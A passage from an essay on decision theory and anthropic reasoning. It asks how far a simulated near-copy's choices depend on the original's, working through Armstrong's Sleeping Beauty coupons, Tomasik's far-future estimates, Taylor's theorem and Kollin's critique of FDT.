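| d = 2s | 98% | 96% |
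| d = 3s | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The formula does not take into account how important a decision is. Two copies of a person can be expected to agree wherever she has a strong preference, which includes many trivial choices and leaves out some momentous ones. For example, she may agonise for months over whether to emigrate because the considerations are so evenly balanced, and her copies might well decide differently, even though both take milk in their tea every day.

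The participant's claim still has some truth to it, since people usually think longer about important decisions. If Mara considers the letter on four separate occasions and goes by her average impression, the noise falls by half. A preference of strength *s* then works like one of strength 2*s*, and the match rate rises from 73% to 96%. This requires her errors to be independent from one occasion to the next, so the repetition may not help much if she is in a bad mood all week.

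The appeal to design is weaker because simulators can adjust a person to match her original only on decisions they know about. They probably know whom a famous person married and whether she supported building simulations, but they can't know about a private decision that left no trace. Mara's original may be on a charity's list of donors, but if she threw the letter away, probably nobody recorded that.

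### Matching choices that reveal nothing

Even with a match rate of 96%, there may be no link between Mara's choice and her original's, as with the twins who shared a temperament. Suppose that *d* is 2*s*. If Mara already knows that she and her original both lean towards giving, her own choice gives her no further evidence about her original's, and the dependence gap is zero.

If she thinks a preference of 2*s* for giving is as likely as one of 2*s* for keeping, the probability that the original gives is 95.5% when she gives and 4.5% when she keeps her money, a difference of 91 percentage points.

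Most people are somewhere in between, with a fair idea of their own character but no certainty about it. The gap shrinks surprisingly slowly as Mara becomes more confident:

| Mara's confidence that they lean towards giving | Match rate | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 96% | 0 |

Keeping the money would surprise someone who was 99% sure of her own generosity. Either it was a slip or she had been wrong about herself, and in this model the probability that she had been wrong rises from 1% to about 30%. What she learns about her own leaning also applies to the original's.

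If Mara values the effect of the original's gift at $1,000,000, EDT therefore recommends giving unless she is more than about 99.998% sure of her leaning, and nobody knows themselves that well. If she values it at $2,000 and the simulation is just as faithful, EDT recommends keeping the money once she is about 97.5% sure.

### People who face the same choice twice

Nobody has compared a simulated person's decisions with the original's. The nearest evidence comes from economists who gave the same person the same risky choice twice and typically found that roughly a quarter of the answers changed. They were testing theories of how people choose between gambles, so applying their results to Mara requires an inference.

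Someone who returns to a laboratory after a few days is rather like a near-copy of the person who came the first time. She has the same brain and nearly the same tastes, and she faces the same question in a slightly different state of mind. If she chooses differently a quarter of the time, a low-cost simulation of her probably wouldn't match her first choices much more often than she does.

A simulation could exceed this rate, however. A copy can start from the moment the original read the letter, whereas the returning subject has lived several more days and may remember some of her earlier answers. The choices were also unusual, because experimenters testing theories of risk tend to pick gambles that are close in value, and people have little reason to think hard when the stakes are small. People would presumably be more consistent about a large decision, such as whether to sell their house.

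An average of 25% is also hard to apply to any one decision. In the noise model, the average would be 25% if every question were moderately difficult, with *d* about equal to *s*, so that people chose the option they preferred about 85% of the time. It would also be 25% if half the questions were so easy that nobody ever switched and people chose at random on the other half. Mara does not know which kind of question the famine letter is.

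A 75% match rate does not determine the dependence gap either, because the gap also depends on how people divide on the choice. If they divide evenly, someone who knows nothing else about herself should think her counterpart 75% likely to give if she gives and 25% likely if she does not, a gap of 0.5. But if 80% of people give, two strangers picked at random would already match 68% of the time, so a 75% match rate is only slightly higher. Her counterpart is then about 84% likely to give if she gives and 62.5% likely if she does not, a gap of about 0.22.

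Under EDT, Mara should give away her $1,000 with the first gap if she values the original's gift at more than $2,000, and with the second if she values it at more than about $4,600. Both figures assume she knows only how people in general respond to such letters. If she also knows that she has given to every famine appeal for ten years, the gap is probably even smaller.

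## Adding up effects across base and simulated copies, 2011 to 2016

Those figures all compare one simulated Mara with one original. A posthuman civilisation might run thousands of Maras, and other civilisations might run thousands more. If Mara wants her choice to do as much good as possible, she has to add up the effects of what they all do without knowing which one she is, and she can easily count the same copy twice.

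### Buying the same bet twice

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, approached this problem through a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. In one version, a machine tosses a fair coin, then creates one woman in a room if the coin lands heads, or two identical women in identical rooms if it lands tails. (In the better-known version, experimenters wake the same woman once after heads and twice after tails, erasing her memory between wakings.) Each woman knows all this but not how the coin landed. The puzzle is how probable she should think heads is.

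Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random person among those who actually exist. At least one woman would have woken up either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she should reason as if she were a random person among all those who might have existed. She could be the woman created after heads or either of the two created after tails. These three possibilities are equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

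Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter. If the machine ran a million times and every woman guessed tails, about two-thirds of the women would be right, but they would be right in only half of the runs.

Armstrong therefore set the probabilities aside and asked what the woman should do. Suppose that whoever wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants money only for some cause outside herself. If each woman pays £*x*, the cause loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. The expected gain is

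½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. The calculation uses only the fair coin and the number of purchases. She never has to estimate how likely she is to be a particular woman.

This assumes that she may treat both purchases as hers to decide. Armstrong made the assumption an axiom, under which identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences should decide "as if they were a single agent simultaneously controlling all their (correlated) decisions". A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept the axiom, since neither woman's purchase causes the other's. The axiom is easier to avoid in the version with one woman, because before the experiment she would want her later selves to pay up to 67p and could resolve to do so.

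The right price also depends on what the women care about. If they want to maximise the total welfare of everyone the machine creates, the price is still 67p. If they care about average welfare, the second purchase adds nothing to the average and the price falls to 50p. Armstrong originally gave 50p for selfish women as well, but in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) found that the price depends on what selfishness means. A woman who would regard whoever wakes after heads as herself should pay up to 50p. A woman who cares only about one particular body should pay up to 67p, because after heads there is a 50% chance that this body would not have existed and so would have lost nothing.

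### Odds and effects

Armstrong also observed that EDT combined with SSA generally leads to the same decisions as CDT combined with SIA. Under EDT, buying a coupon is evidence that any duplicate buys one too, so a woman who wants to help a cause counts both purchases. Under CDT, she counts only her own. The highest price she should pay is therefore:

| Probability of heads | She counts only her own purchase | She counts both purchases after tails |
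|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | 50p | 67p |
| 1/3 (SIA) | 67p | 80p |

The extra woman is counted once in each route to 67p, either in the odds or in the effects. She is counted twice in the 80p price, because she both makes tails more probable and doubles the profit from tails. At just under 80p, the cause loses about 80p after heads and gains about 40p after tails, an average loss of about 20p a run.

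The women described so far are exact copies, but Armstrong's theory also covers agents who differ. The 2017 paper handles them with a *linking*, a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, such as "We will both decide alike." A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will decide alike will both cooperate, so their belief is correct. If they believe they will decide differently, they will both defect, so that belief is false. Under Armstrong's theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds.

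In one of Armstrong's examples, each woman has an independent 50% chance of finding the coupon pretty and valuing it at 5p more than its payout. They can still count on making the same decision if the price is below 67p or above 72p. But the example covers only differences that the agents can allow for in advance. Armstrong left out cases where decisions are probably but not certainly linked, as Mara's and her original's would be if the simulation were only roughly faithful.

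### Short-term and long-term altruism

In the 2016 essay, Tomasik applied the idea of deciding for all of one's copies to the question of whether altruists should focus on the far future. Some altruists believe that almost nothing matters except influencing the far future, because it could contain so many minds. Tomasik called the extreme version of this view "far-future fanaticism". The simulation argument weakens it because most simulations of twenty-first-century Earth probably end soon. Simulating a later civilisation with planet-sized computers would take a planet-sized computer. Actions aimed at the far future are therefore wasted in most simulations, whereas relieving suffering now helps somebody in every world whose inhabitants can suffer.

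Tomasik measured everything in "sent-years". One sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life, weighted by its mental complexity.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | number of civilisations about to colonise space |
| N | sent-years that each of them will go on to compute, on average |
| E | sent-years on Earth over the next century or two |
| f_C | fraction of those civilisations that began as humans on Earth |
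| f_E | fraction of E that is human |
| f_N | fraction of all computed sent-years belonging to simulated people who think they are humans on Earth |
| T | how many times more it matters to influence a sent-year in the far future, where experiences may be more intense and easier to control |
| D | discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future |

Only fairly complete simulations count towards f_N. Tomasik excluded those with just one or a few people in them.

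The first derivation uses SSA and CDT. Biological humans before space colonisation have C × f_C × E × f_E sent-years between them, and simulated humans have C × N × f_N. The probability P_b that a person is biological is the biological share of the total. C cancels out, leaving

P_b = (f_C × E × f_E) / (N × f_N + f_C × E × f_E)

If she is biological, acting for the far future has an expected impact of N × T × D. If she is simulated, it achieves nothing, because her world has no far future. The expected long-term impact L is therefore P_b × N × T × D. Acting for the short term has an impact S of E in either case. Dividing gives

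L/S = P_b × N × T × D / E

The second derivation follows Armstrong. The agent thinks of herself as all her copies at once and adds up what they achieve. Let f_y be the fraction of human sent-years that belong to her copies. She has f_y × C × f_C × E × f_E sent-years of biological copies and f_y × C × N × f_N of simulated ones. If they all act for the far future, only the biological ones achieve anything:

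L = (biological copies) × N × T × D

If they all act for the short term, every copy does some good:

S = (biological copies + simulated copies) × E

The number of biological copies divided by the total number of copies is again P_b, so L/S is unchanged. CDT with self-sampling counts the simulated copies when calculating the odds, while Armstrong's method counts them when adding up the effects.

Tomasik illustrated this with a cartoon of one real Earth and three simulated ones. One civilisation in four is human, N is 6.5 × E, and f_N is 3/26 of f_E. With f_E and E cancelled out,

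P_b = ¼ / (6.5 × 3/26 + ¼) = ¼ / (¾ + ¼) = ¼

as anyone counting the Earths would expect. L/S is then ¼ × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T × D.

### An estimate of ten million

To put real numbers in, Tomasik assumed that civilisations simulate humans in proportion to how common humans are among them. The formula then reduces to

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

where F is the fraction of all computed sent-years that goes into simulating planets on the verge of colonising space. Tomasik thought E/N might be below 10⁻³⁰. If F is much larger than that, L/S is approximately T × D / F, and the size of the future drops out. A bigger future means more minds to influence, but also more computers running simulations of people who wrongly think that they can influence it.

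Tomasik's inputs were:

- D = 10⁻³. One factor of 0.1 reflects how hard it is to know whether an action aimed at the far future will help or harm. Another factor of 0.01 reflects the chance that later generations, or the AI systems they build, will override it.
- T = 10⁴. This would follow if 0.01% of the far future's experience were 10⁸ times as intense as ordinary experience on Earth.
- F = 10⁻⁶. About one part in 10,000 of computed experience goes into simulating the past, and 1% of that covers the period just before space colonisation.

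These figures give L/S = 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷, so acting for the far future comes out ten million times better. This is much smaller than the factor of 10³⁰ that a fanatic might have claimed.

Tomasik had little confidence in the figure. F could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵, and the essay uses single values where a proper calculation would average over the range of possibilities. T may be the least certain input, since it depends on a guess about how intense a tiny fraction of future experience will be. With Tomasik's T and D, the long term matters about ten times as much as the short term even if civilisations spend all their computing power on simulations like ours. But if future experiences are about as intense as present ones, T is close to 1, and the short term matters more whenever F is above 10⁻³. Tomasik thought that more careful work would probably still favour the far future,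 though by much less than its advocates supposed.

The calculation also depends on moral assumptions. If a thousand identical simulations of a suffering animal are no worse than one, relieving the suffering in all of them is no better than relieving it in one, and much of the short-term advantage disappears. Tomasik found that view implausible. He repeated Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so if duplicates added nothing, nobody could make the world better or worse by affecting what people feel.

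Ordinary causation adds another complication. One of Tomasik's examples of short-term altruism is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. In a simulation, this might save computing power, which the simulators could use to run more Earths with more insects.

### When the number of simulations is uncertain

The two derivations agree only if the agent knows how common simulations are. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody runs any simulations and a 50% chance that each original has a billion simulated copies, with an equally large real future in both cases. By self-sampling, she is about 50% likely to be biological, because she certainly is in the first case and almost certainly isn't in the second. By Armstrong's method, she has on average one biological copy and half a billion simulated ones, so the fraction that multiplies N × T × D / E is about one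 in 500 million.

Some fanatics had used this discrepancy to defend their position, arguing that there is always some reasonable chance of not being in a simulation, and that the stakes in that case are so large that the far future should take priority. Tomasik replied that this works only if a person thinks of herself as a single one of her copies. If her reasoning settles what all of them do, short-term help may also be repeated an astronomical number of times. He reckoned that even a 1% chance that simulations are fairly common would keep the ratio within a factor of about 100 of the original estimate.

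CDT gives the same ratio as Armstrong's method if the agent uses SIA instead of SSA. SIA multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the number of people in her position that it implies, so she becomes almost certain that the simulations exist. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with a trillion trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true. A follower of Armstrong's theory can make the same choices while still thinking that the simulations have a 50% chance of existing. She gives that possibility more weight in her decision because her choice would do more good if they exist.

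### Three ways for the copies to match

So far, the simulated copies all decide as the original does. Tomasik knew that this might not hold, perhaps because brains depend on physics that takes too many resources to simulate, so he considered three cases.

If the copies are identical to the original, the agent adds up what all of them do, as before.

If the simulated copies are identical only to one another, the biological people run one algorithm and the simulated people all run another. The agent can't tell which one she is running. Tomasik gave each algorithm a probability of 1/2 and, for each, added up the effects of everyone who runs it. The factors of 1/2 cancel, so L/S is unchanged.

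If the copies are all different, no one's choice determines anyone else's. The agent has probability P_b of being biological and counts only the effects of her own choice, so the calculation and the ratio are the same as in the first derivation.

Tomasik concluded that the finding "seems fairly robust", while noting that it might not hold in every case. It depends heavily on the even odds in the case with two algorithms. The following check, which is not Tomasik's, uses one original and three simulations. With even odds,

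L = ½ × N × T × D

S = ½ × E + ½ × 3E = 2E

so L/S is ¼ × N × T × D / E, as Tomasik found. But there are three simulated people and only one original. If the agent instead sets the odds in proportion to their numbers, she has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of running the simulated algorithm:

L = ¼ × N × T × D

S = ¼ × E + ¾ × 3E = 2.5E

The fraction falls from 1/4 to 1/10 because the three simulations make it more likely that she is simulated and also triple the good she does if she is. Counting them twice is the same mistake as paying 80p for the coupon.

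| How the copies match | Chance of being the original | L, in units of N × T × D | S, in units of E | Fraction in L/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four identical | not needed | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Simulations identical only to one another | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Simulations identical only to one another | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1/10 |
| All four different | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

It can lead to worse decisions. Suppose N × T × D is 6E. If all four people act for the far future, the original does 6E of good and the others do none. If all four act for the short term, they do 4E in total, so they should act for the far future. They do so if the fraction is 1/4, which makes L/S 1.5, but if it is 1/10, L/S is 0.6 and they act for the short term, doing only 4E of good.

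The error grows with the number of simulations. Tomasik's figures imply about 10²⁴ simulated people for each biological one, and counting them twice would turn the estimate of 10⁷ into about 10⁻¹⁷. The short term would then appear to matter far more, only because of how the agent had assigned the odds.

Even odds avoid the error but are hard to justify as beliefs. They give the original a probability of 1/2 and each simulation 1/6, although all four people have indistinguishable experiences. Elga's principle would give each person 1/4. Tomasik called even odds a "naive approach" and said he was a bit confused about how to reason when unsure which algorithm one is.

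A causalist can accept Elga's odds and still get 1/4, since she counts only the effects of her own act. A follower of EDT can't ignore the other simulations so easily, because her act is evidence of what they do. If she uses Elga's odds, she gets 1/10. She can avoid this by choosing a policy in advance for everyone who might be in her position, as in UDT, and adding up the results without asking which of them she is.

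### Less influence, same ranking

The Felicifia contributor had worried that people in a loose re-enactment have less influence on the base universe. This worry and Tomasik's result can both be right, even though his ratio is the same whether or not the copies match.

Suppose that the dependence gap between any two of the four people is *g*, and that each thinks she is equally likely to be any of them. If she acts for the far future, there is a 1/4 chance that she is the original and a 3/4 chance that she is a simulation whose choice makes the original's more probable by *g*. If she acts for the short term, she helps her own world and makes it more probable by *g* that each of the other three gets help too. Under EDT,

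L = N × T × D × (1 + 3g)/4

S = E × (1 + 3g)

As *g* falls from 1 to 0, both totals shrink to a quarter of their original size, but L/S stays at ¼ × N × T × D / E. A less faithful simulation therefore reduces the good she can expect to accompany her choice, but doesn't change which choice is better.

This no longer holds if she knows she is simulated. Acting for the far future is then worth only g × N × T × D to her, while acting for the short term is worth E × (1 + 3g). The fraction in L/S is g/(1 + 3g), which is 1/4 for exact copies, 1/5 if g is 0.5, and zero if there is no link. The contributor's worry applies in full to someone in this position. But an exact copy could never have good grounds for believing she is simulated, since her original would have the same evidence and draw the same conclusion.

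The ranking can also change if the simulations resemble one another more than they resemble the original, as they might if the simulators use the same simplified brain model each time. With a gap of 0.9 between simulations and 0.5 between each simulation and the original, the fraction is about 0.20 instead of 0.25. With gaps of 1 and 0, the fraction is 1/10, as in the double-counting case.

Finally, the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if both options lose value at the same rate. If Mara doesn't give, she keeps $1,000, which is worth the same to her however well she matches anyone. If she is equally likely to be the original or the only copy, a gift whose effect she values at $1,500 is worth $750 to her under CDT. Under EDT it is worth $1,500 × (1 + g)/2, where g is the gap, so she should give if g is above 1/3.

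### Why the two methods agree

The agreement between Tomasik's derivations is an instance of a more general result, which Jessica Taylor proved in 2016. If an agent is following the policy that UDT recommends, CDT with SIA never gives her a reason to depart from it. This holds for any problem in which the agent may face the same observation several times without remembering the other occasions, including problems in which a predictor runs copies of her.

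The proof starts with a tiny change to a policy, such as taking one box slightly more often. The change in the policy's overall value is a sum over all the occasions when the agent might face the choice. Each term is the expected number of times that occasion occurs, multiplied by the gain from switching on that occasion alone. Because the change is tiny, the chance of switching on two occasions at once is small enough to ignore. SIA assigns each occasion a probability proportional to how often it is expected to occur, so CDT's estimate of the gain is the same sum multiplied by a constant. If CDT recommended a switch, the change would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best one.

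In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer credit essentially the same result to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who published it in 1997. The 2024 paper illustrates the result with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 75% accurate. The predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads it fills the box at random. On average, taking one box then yields $750,000 and taking both yields $251,000.

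The agent is in the simulation with probability 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA. At the usual stakes, CDT recommends taking one box with either figure. Suppose instead that the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxers still average $750,000, and two-boxers now average $650,000. Under SIA, a 1/3 chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing $400,000, so CDT recommends taking one box. Under SSA, a 1/4 chance of causing the gain doesn't outweigh a 3/4 chance of the loss, so CDT recommends taking both. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about Sleeping Beauty. When the payoffs from separate awakenings add up, a follower of CDT who gives heads a probability of 1/3 always maximises her expected total, but one who gives it 1/2 sometimes fails to.

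The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because CDT with SIA can also endorse a bad policy. Suppose two indistinguishable copies each press a red or a green button, and a cause they both support gets $10 if both press green, $1 if both press red and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press green. But if their policy is to press red, each copy expects the other to press red, and CDT endorses doing the same because switching alone would lose the $1. A UDT agent compares the two policies as wholes and picks green.

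The theorem also doesn't directly cover near-copies, because every copy in it follows the same policy. Cooper and colleagues extend it to agents who only partly resemble each other. In one of their examples, Dorothea has a twin, Theodora, who reasons much as she does but is less decisive. Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority's choice five times out of six. Dorothea can reason as if she might be one of those simulations, and with suitable odds CDT again endorses the best policy. The method works if Theodora's behaviour changes smoothly with Dorothea's policy, but it can fail if her behaviour jumps suddenly, for instance if she cooperates only when Dorothea is certain to.

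It also connects the two women less closely than FDT does. At any moment, Dorothea is either choosing her own act or influencing Theodora's, whereas under FDT one output determines both. And if she knows that Theodora has never simulated anybody, it is not obvious why she should think she might be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as she does, whatever it is made of. A causalist who rejects this will be certain that she is Dorothea, and she will defect.

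## Whether a near-copy's choice still depends on yours, 2017 to 2022

Dorothea can calculate how much her choice affects Theodora's because the example includes a formula for Theodora's behaviour, but nobody has such a formula for a real person and her simulation. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the problems of agents who are part of the world they reason about, and who may therefore share it with things that closely resemble them. They wrote that one idea is to treat exact copies as entirely under the agent's "logical control" and to let this control "drop off sharply" as the resemblance weakens, but then asked how this would work.

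An agent can be misled if she tests whether similar agents choose as she does by acting at random now and then. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a guard who would never steal. If the applicant steals only when a mental coin toss tells her to, the interviewer may not foresee it, so she would conclude from her experiments that stealing is safe. But if she stole as a matter of policy, she would not get the job. Mara would have a similar problem even if she could watch the original. If she let a coin decide about the famine letter, the original's coin might well land the other way, and Mara would conclude that their choices were unconnected, even if they nearly always agree when they think the matter through.

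### Acting for the same reasons

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) treats one agent's choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice, evidence that weakens gradually as the agents become less alike. He considers whether agents in distant parts of a large universe should take account of each other's values, starting from a version of Hofstadter's game. Each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

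Oesterheld thought cooperation was clearly right among exact copies, and then considered copies with slight differences. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the rules in Arial instead of Times New Roman. The correlation stays strong as long as the differences do not affect anyone's reasoning, but it doesn't have to be very strong. EDT recommends cooperating if the dependence gap between the player and each of the others is more than 5/38, or about 0.13.

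Extra knowledge can lead EDT to recommend defecting, as CDT does, even when the players are just as alike. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right reads a player's card and tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Once she believes him, she learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so EDT recommends defecting. He tells all the players something similar, and most of them defect. They would have done better if they had committed to cooperating before they met him, which is why Oesterheld favours choosing policies in advance, as in UDT.

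The paper also states that if someone does something only because of some consideration, her action gives her no evidence about what people who do not know or care about that consideration will do. Cooperating for Hofstadter's reasons is therefore no evidence about whether people who dismiss his argument will cooperate.

This rule could weaken Mara's case for giving. Suppose she would normally throw the letter away, but a book on decision theory persuades her that her choice mirrors her original's in the base universe. If the original never read such a book, or read one and thought it was nonsense, Mara's gift is almost no evidence of what the original did. A gift made out of ordinary sympathy would be better evidence, since the original probably felt sympathy too.

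Oesterheld distinguished this kind of correlation from the one in the smoking lesion problem, which comes from a common cause. The correlation between agents with the same algorithm is "logical", because one agent's cooperation implies that every other instance of the algorithm cooperates.

An imperfect simulation doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the simulators changed the original's algorithm, Mara's giving no longer implies that the original gives. Their choices are still correlated because both derive from the original's brain, which looks more like a common cause. EDT takes such a correlation into account whenever the act still provides new evidence, but FDT was designed to ignore common causes like the lesion.

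Oesterheld's argument can work with weak correlations because a large universe contains many agents. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators. Mara has only one original, so a dependence gap of 0.01 is worth only 1% of the value she places on the original's gift.

### The twin with a whiteboard

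Carlsmith argued in 2021 that an agent can, for practical purposes, control what an exact copy does. In his example, the authorities copy a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. They put the copies far apart in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Each copy can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, even if they are light-years apart. If somebody offered them $10,000,000 to make the boards differ, they would fail. Carlsmith concluded that CDT is wrong to recommend taking the $1,000, though he found this kind of control extremely strange.

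Carlsmith then considered small differences between the twins, such as copying errors, a blue hat for one and a red hat for the other, or some randomness in their surroundings. The twins might no longer be able to choose what appears on each other's whiteboards. But he thought their decisions about the money would very plausibly remain strongly correlated, and that each should take the correlation into account to the extent it persists.

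Some differences between twins, unlike a difference in hats, can weaken the link between their choices. Suppose one twin sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen. Some people would then decide that they could no longer affect the outcome and might as well take the money. The twin who chose first saw no light, so its choice may be a poor guide to what the second twin will do.

Carlsmith admitted that the sense of control is strongest when an agent can do anything, for any reason, and the copy always does the same. It weakens if the two match only when they are deliberating seriously about real money. But he held that the correlation under the real incentives should guide the choice. By this standard, Mara could doodle quite differently from her original and still have good reason to think that they respond to famine letters in the same way.

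This is enough for EDT, but FDT also requires that one function produce both choices.

### Two graphs of the same dilemma

Soares and Levinstein treated a near-copy's choice as depending on the agent's own, without much argument. Their FDT agent cooperates with her twin because the twin is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, found no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough, and argued that it would not be.

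The argument compares two versions of UDT, and it also applies to FDT. The *counterfactual version* sets the output of the agent's function, as the FDT formula does. The *conditional version* uses ordinary conditional probabilities. It is the updateless EDT that MacDermott and colleagues later suggested as a substitute for FDT.

Kollin's first graph shows two players who follow the ideal theory perfectly. A single node at the top stands for what the theory recommends in every possible situation, and an arrow leads from it to each player's act. If either player sets the top node to "cooperate", both acts change, so both versions of the theory recommend cooperating.

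Real agents can't follow the ideal theory perfectly, because they have limited time and computing power. One might estimate expected utilities by random sampling, for example, while another relies on rules of thumb. The second graph therefore has three levels. The ideal theory is still at the top, but its two arrows now lead to two nodes, one for each player's approximation. A single arrow leads from each approximation to that player's act.

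In this graph, no arrow leads from one player's approximation to the other player's act, so a player who sets her own approximation to "cooperate" changes her own act but not her twin's. Whatever her twin does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting, so the counterfactual version recommends defecting, as CDT does.

The conditional version still takes the correlation into account, because both approximations derive from the same ideal. Suppose that each player does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a player thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The probability that her twin cooperates is then 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, if she cooperates, and 18% if she defects. At the standard stakes, cooperating is worth $820,000 and defecting $181,000.

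Kollin adds that this works only if nothing screens off one approximation from the other. As with the twins who shared a temperament, the dependence gap disappears if the player has already worked out what the ideal theory recommends. An updateless agent can try to avoid this by choosing as she would have chosen before she worked it out. However, Demski and Garrabrant list how to be updateless about logical facts among the major open problems in decision theory.

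### How fragile is a shared algorithm?

Kollin compares FDT's cooperation to a trick that would make even CDT cooperate. If a causalist believes that a physically perfect duplicate of her *is* her, she will cooperate with it, since its choice is hers. This does little to support CDT, because painting one of the rooms a slightly different colour would make the duplicate imperfect and end the cooperation. Kollin considers FDT's requirement of an identical algorithm fragile too, though somewhat less so, since an algorithm can stay the same when the matter that runs it changes.

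Under the simple version of FDT, even a difference in the colour of the room can stop a near-copy's choice from depending on yours. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an agent using this version considers changing the recommendation only for agents with exactly her priors, graph and history of observations. Once Carlsmith's twins saw their different hats, neither would include the other in this group. The version that chooses whole policies can handle the different hats, but not a difference in the algorithm itself.

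*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that read each other's source code and use provability logic to decide whether to cooperate. They can cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. This does not help Mara and her original, who have never seen each other's code.

### Attempts to restore the connection

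A defender of FDT might say that agents follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases and only approximate it in hard ones. The prisoner's dilemma against a twin is easy to analyse, so perhaps both players follow the theory exactly there. They would then share a node for the easy cases, and each could affect what the other does.

Kollin replies that the players would have to divide easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same way. If one player treats a single extra case as easy, the two follow different sets of recommendations and no longer share a node. Agents with more computing power will probably solve more cases exactly, so a perfect match is unlikely.

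This reply relies on one node covering a whole set of recommendations. FDT's formula has a node for what the function returns on particular inputs, so two players who both solve this dilemma exactly could share that node even if they differed greatly elsewhere. Kollin considered treating each situation separately, but answered that a continuous range of situations may have no natural division into single cases, and that agents with limited resources may be unable to tell every case apart. He also doubted that agents do exactly what the ideal theory recommends in important real situations. The objection therefore seems strong for a textbook dilemma but weaker for Mara's letter, where she must weigh the charity's record, her savings and what her sister would say.

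Another suggestion is that agents might settle on the same way of approximating the theory because it is the obvious one. Kollin accepts that this could happen, but argues that it helps the conditional version more, because a roughly similar method already raises the correlation, whereas the counterfactual version needs identical methods. An agent with a powerful computer would also have to make her decisions less accurate to match an agent with a weak one.

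A more ingenious proposal relies on the agents' knowledge that their approximations do derive from the ideal theory. Each agent could imagine that she sets the top node and so has partial control over the other player, depending on how accurate the other's approximation is. Kollin doubts that this works, because it is unclear why the agents should not defect if the control is only imaginary.

Even if both players, Ann and Beth, reason this way, cooperation may break down. Ann imagines that she is the ideal agent, and knows that Beth is imagining the same about herself. Beth will therefore think she is in a game between two ideal agents, and will cooperate. Since Ann expects this whatever she does, she defects. Beth reasons the same way, so both defect. Kollin presents this argument tentatively, and it isn't conclusive, because Ann treats Beth's cooperation as fixed even though Beth is reasoning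 exactly as she is. The argument therefore assumes an answer to the original question of whether a near-copy's choice depends on yours.

The conditional version also has difficulties. Agents might start with a few basic principles and improve them as they learn, rather than simplify an ideal theory. Small differences at the start could then make them very different later, and the correlation might be too weak to support cooperation under either version. Agents might also approximate the conditional version so badly that they overlook a strong correlation.

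A commenter on the post rejected the argument's starting point, saying Kollin took "some supposed rules of logical nodes a little too seriously". People add such nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide, and different agents may reasonably draw different pictures. On this view, Mara can use one node for herself and her original if that makes a good model, even though their brains are not identical.

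This is a sensible way to use models, but it needs a standard for a good model. If a graph is good when it predicts how choices vary together, Mara may draw the shared node, but she might then also draw one for a lesion that influences people's choices, and FDT would lose much of what distinguishes it from EDT. If a graph is good when it shows what really depends on her decision, she still has to find out which arrows to draw, which is the problem MacDermott and colleagues raised.

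Soares and Levinstein's own examples raise the same difficulty. They describe a predictor who looks only at people's eye colour. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, he will predict a blue-eyed agent's choice very well, but they hold that she should take both because his prediction does not depend on her algorithm. They also say that an agent can partly infer such dependences from her conditional probabilities. A crude simulation of Mara's original lies between a perfect copy and a note of her eye colour, and conditional probabilities alone don't show where the dependence ends.

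### How likely the functions must be to match

The most direct reply to Kollin is that the two players might be running the same approximation. Kollin accepts the principle but thinks the probability is too low to matter, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection between their choices. He doesn't say how high the probability would have to be to matter.

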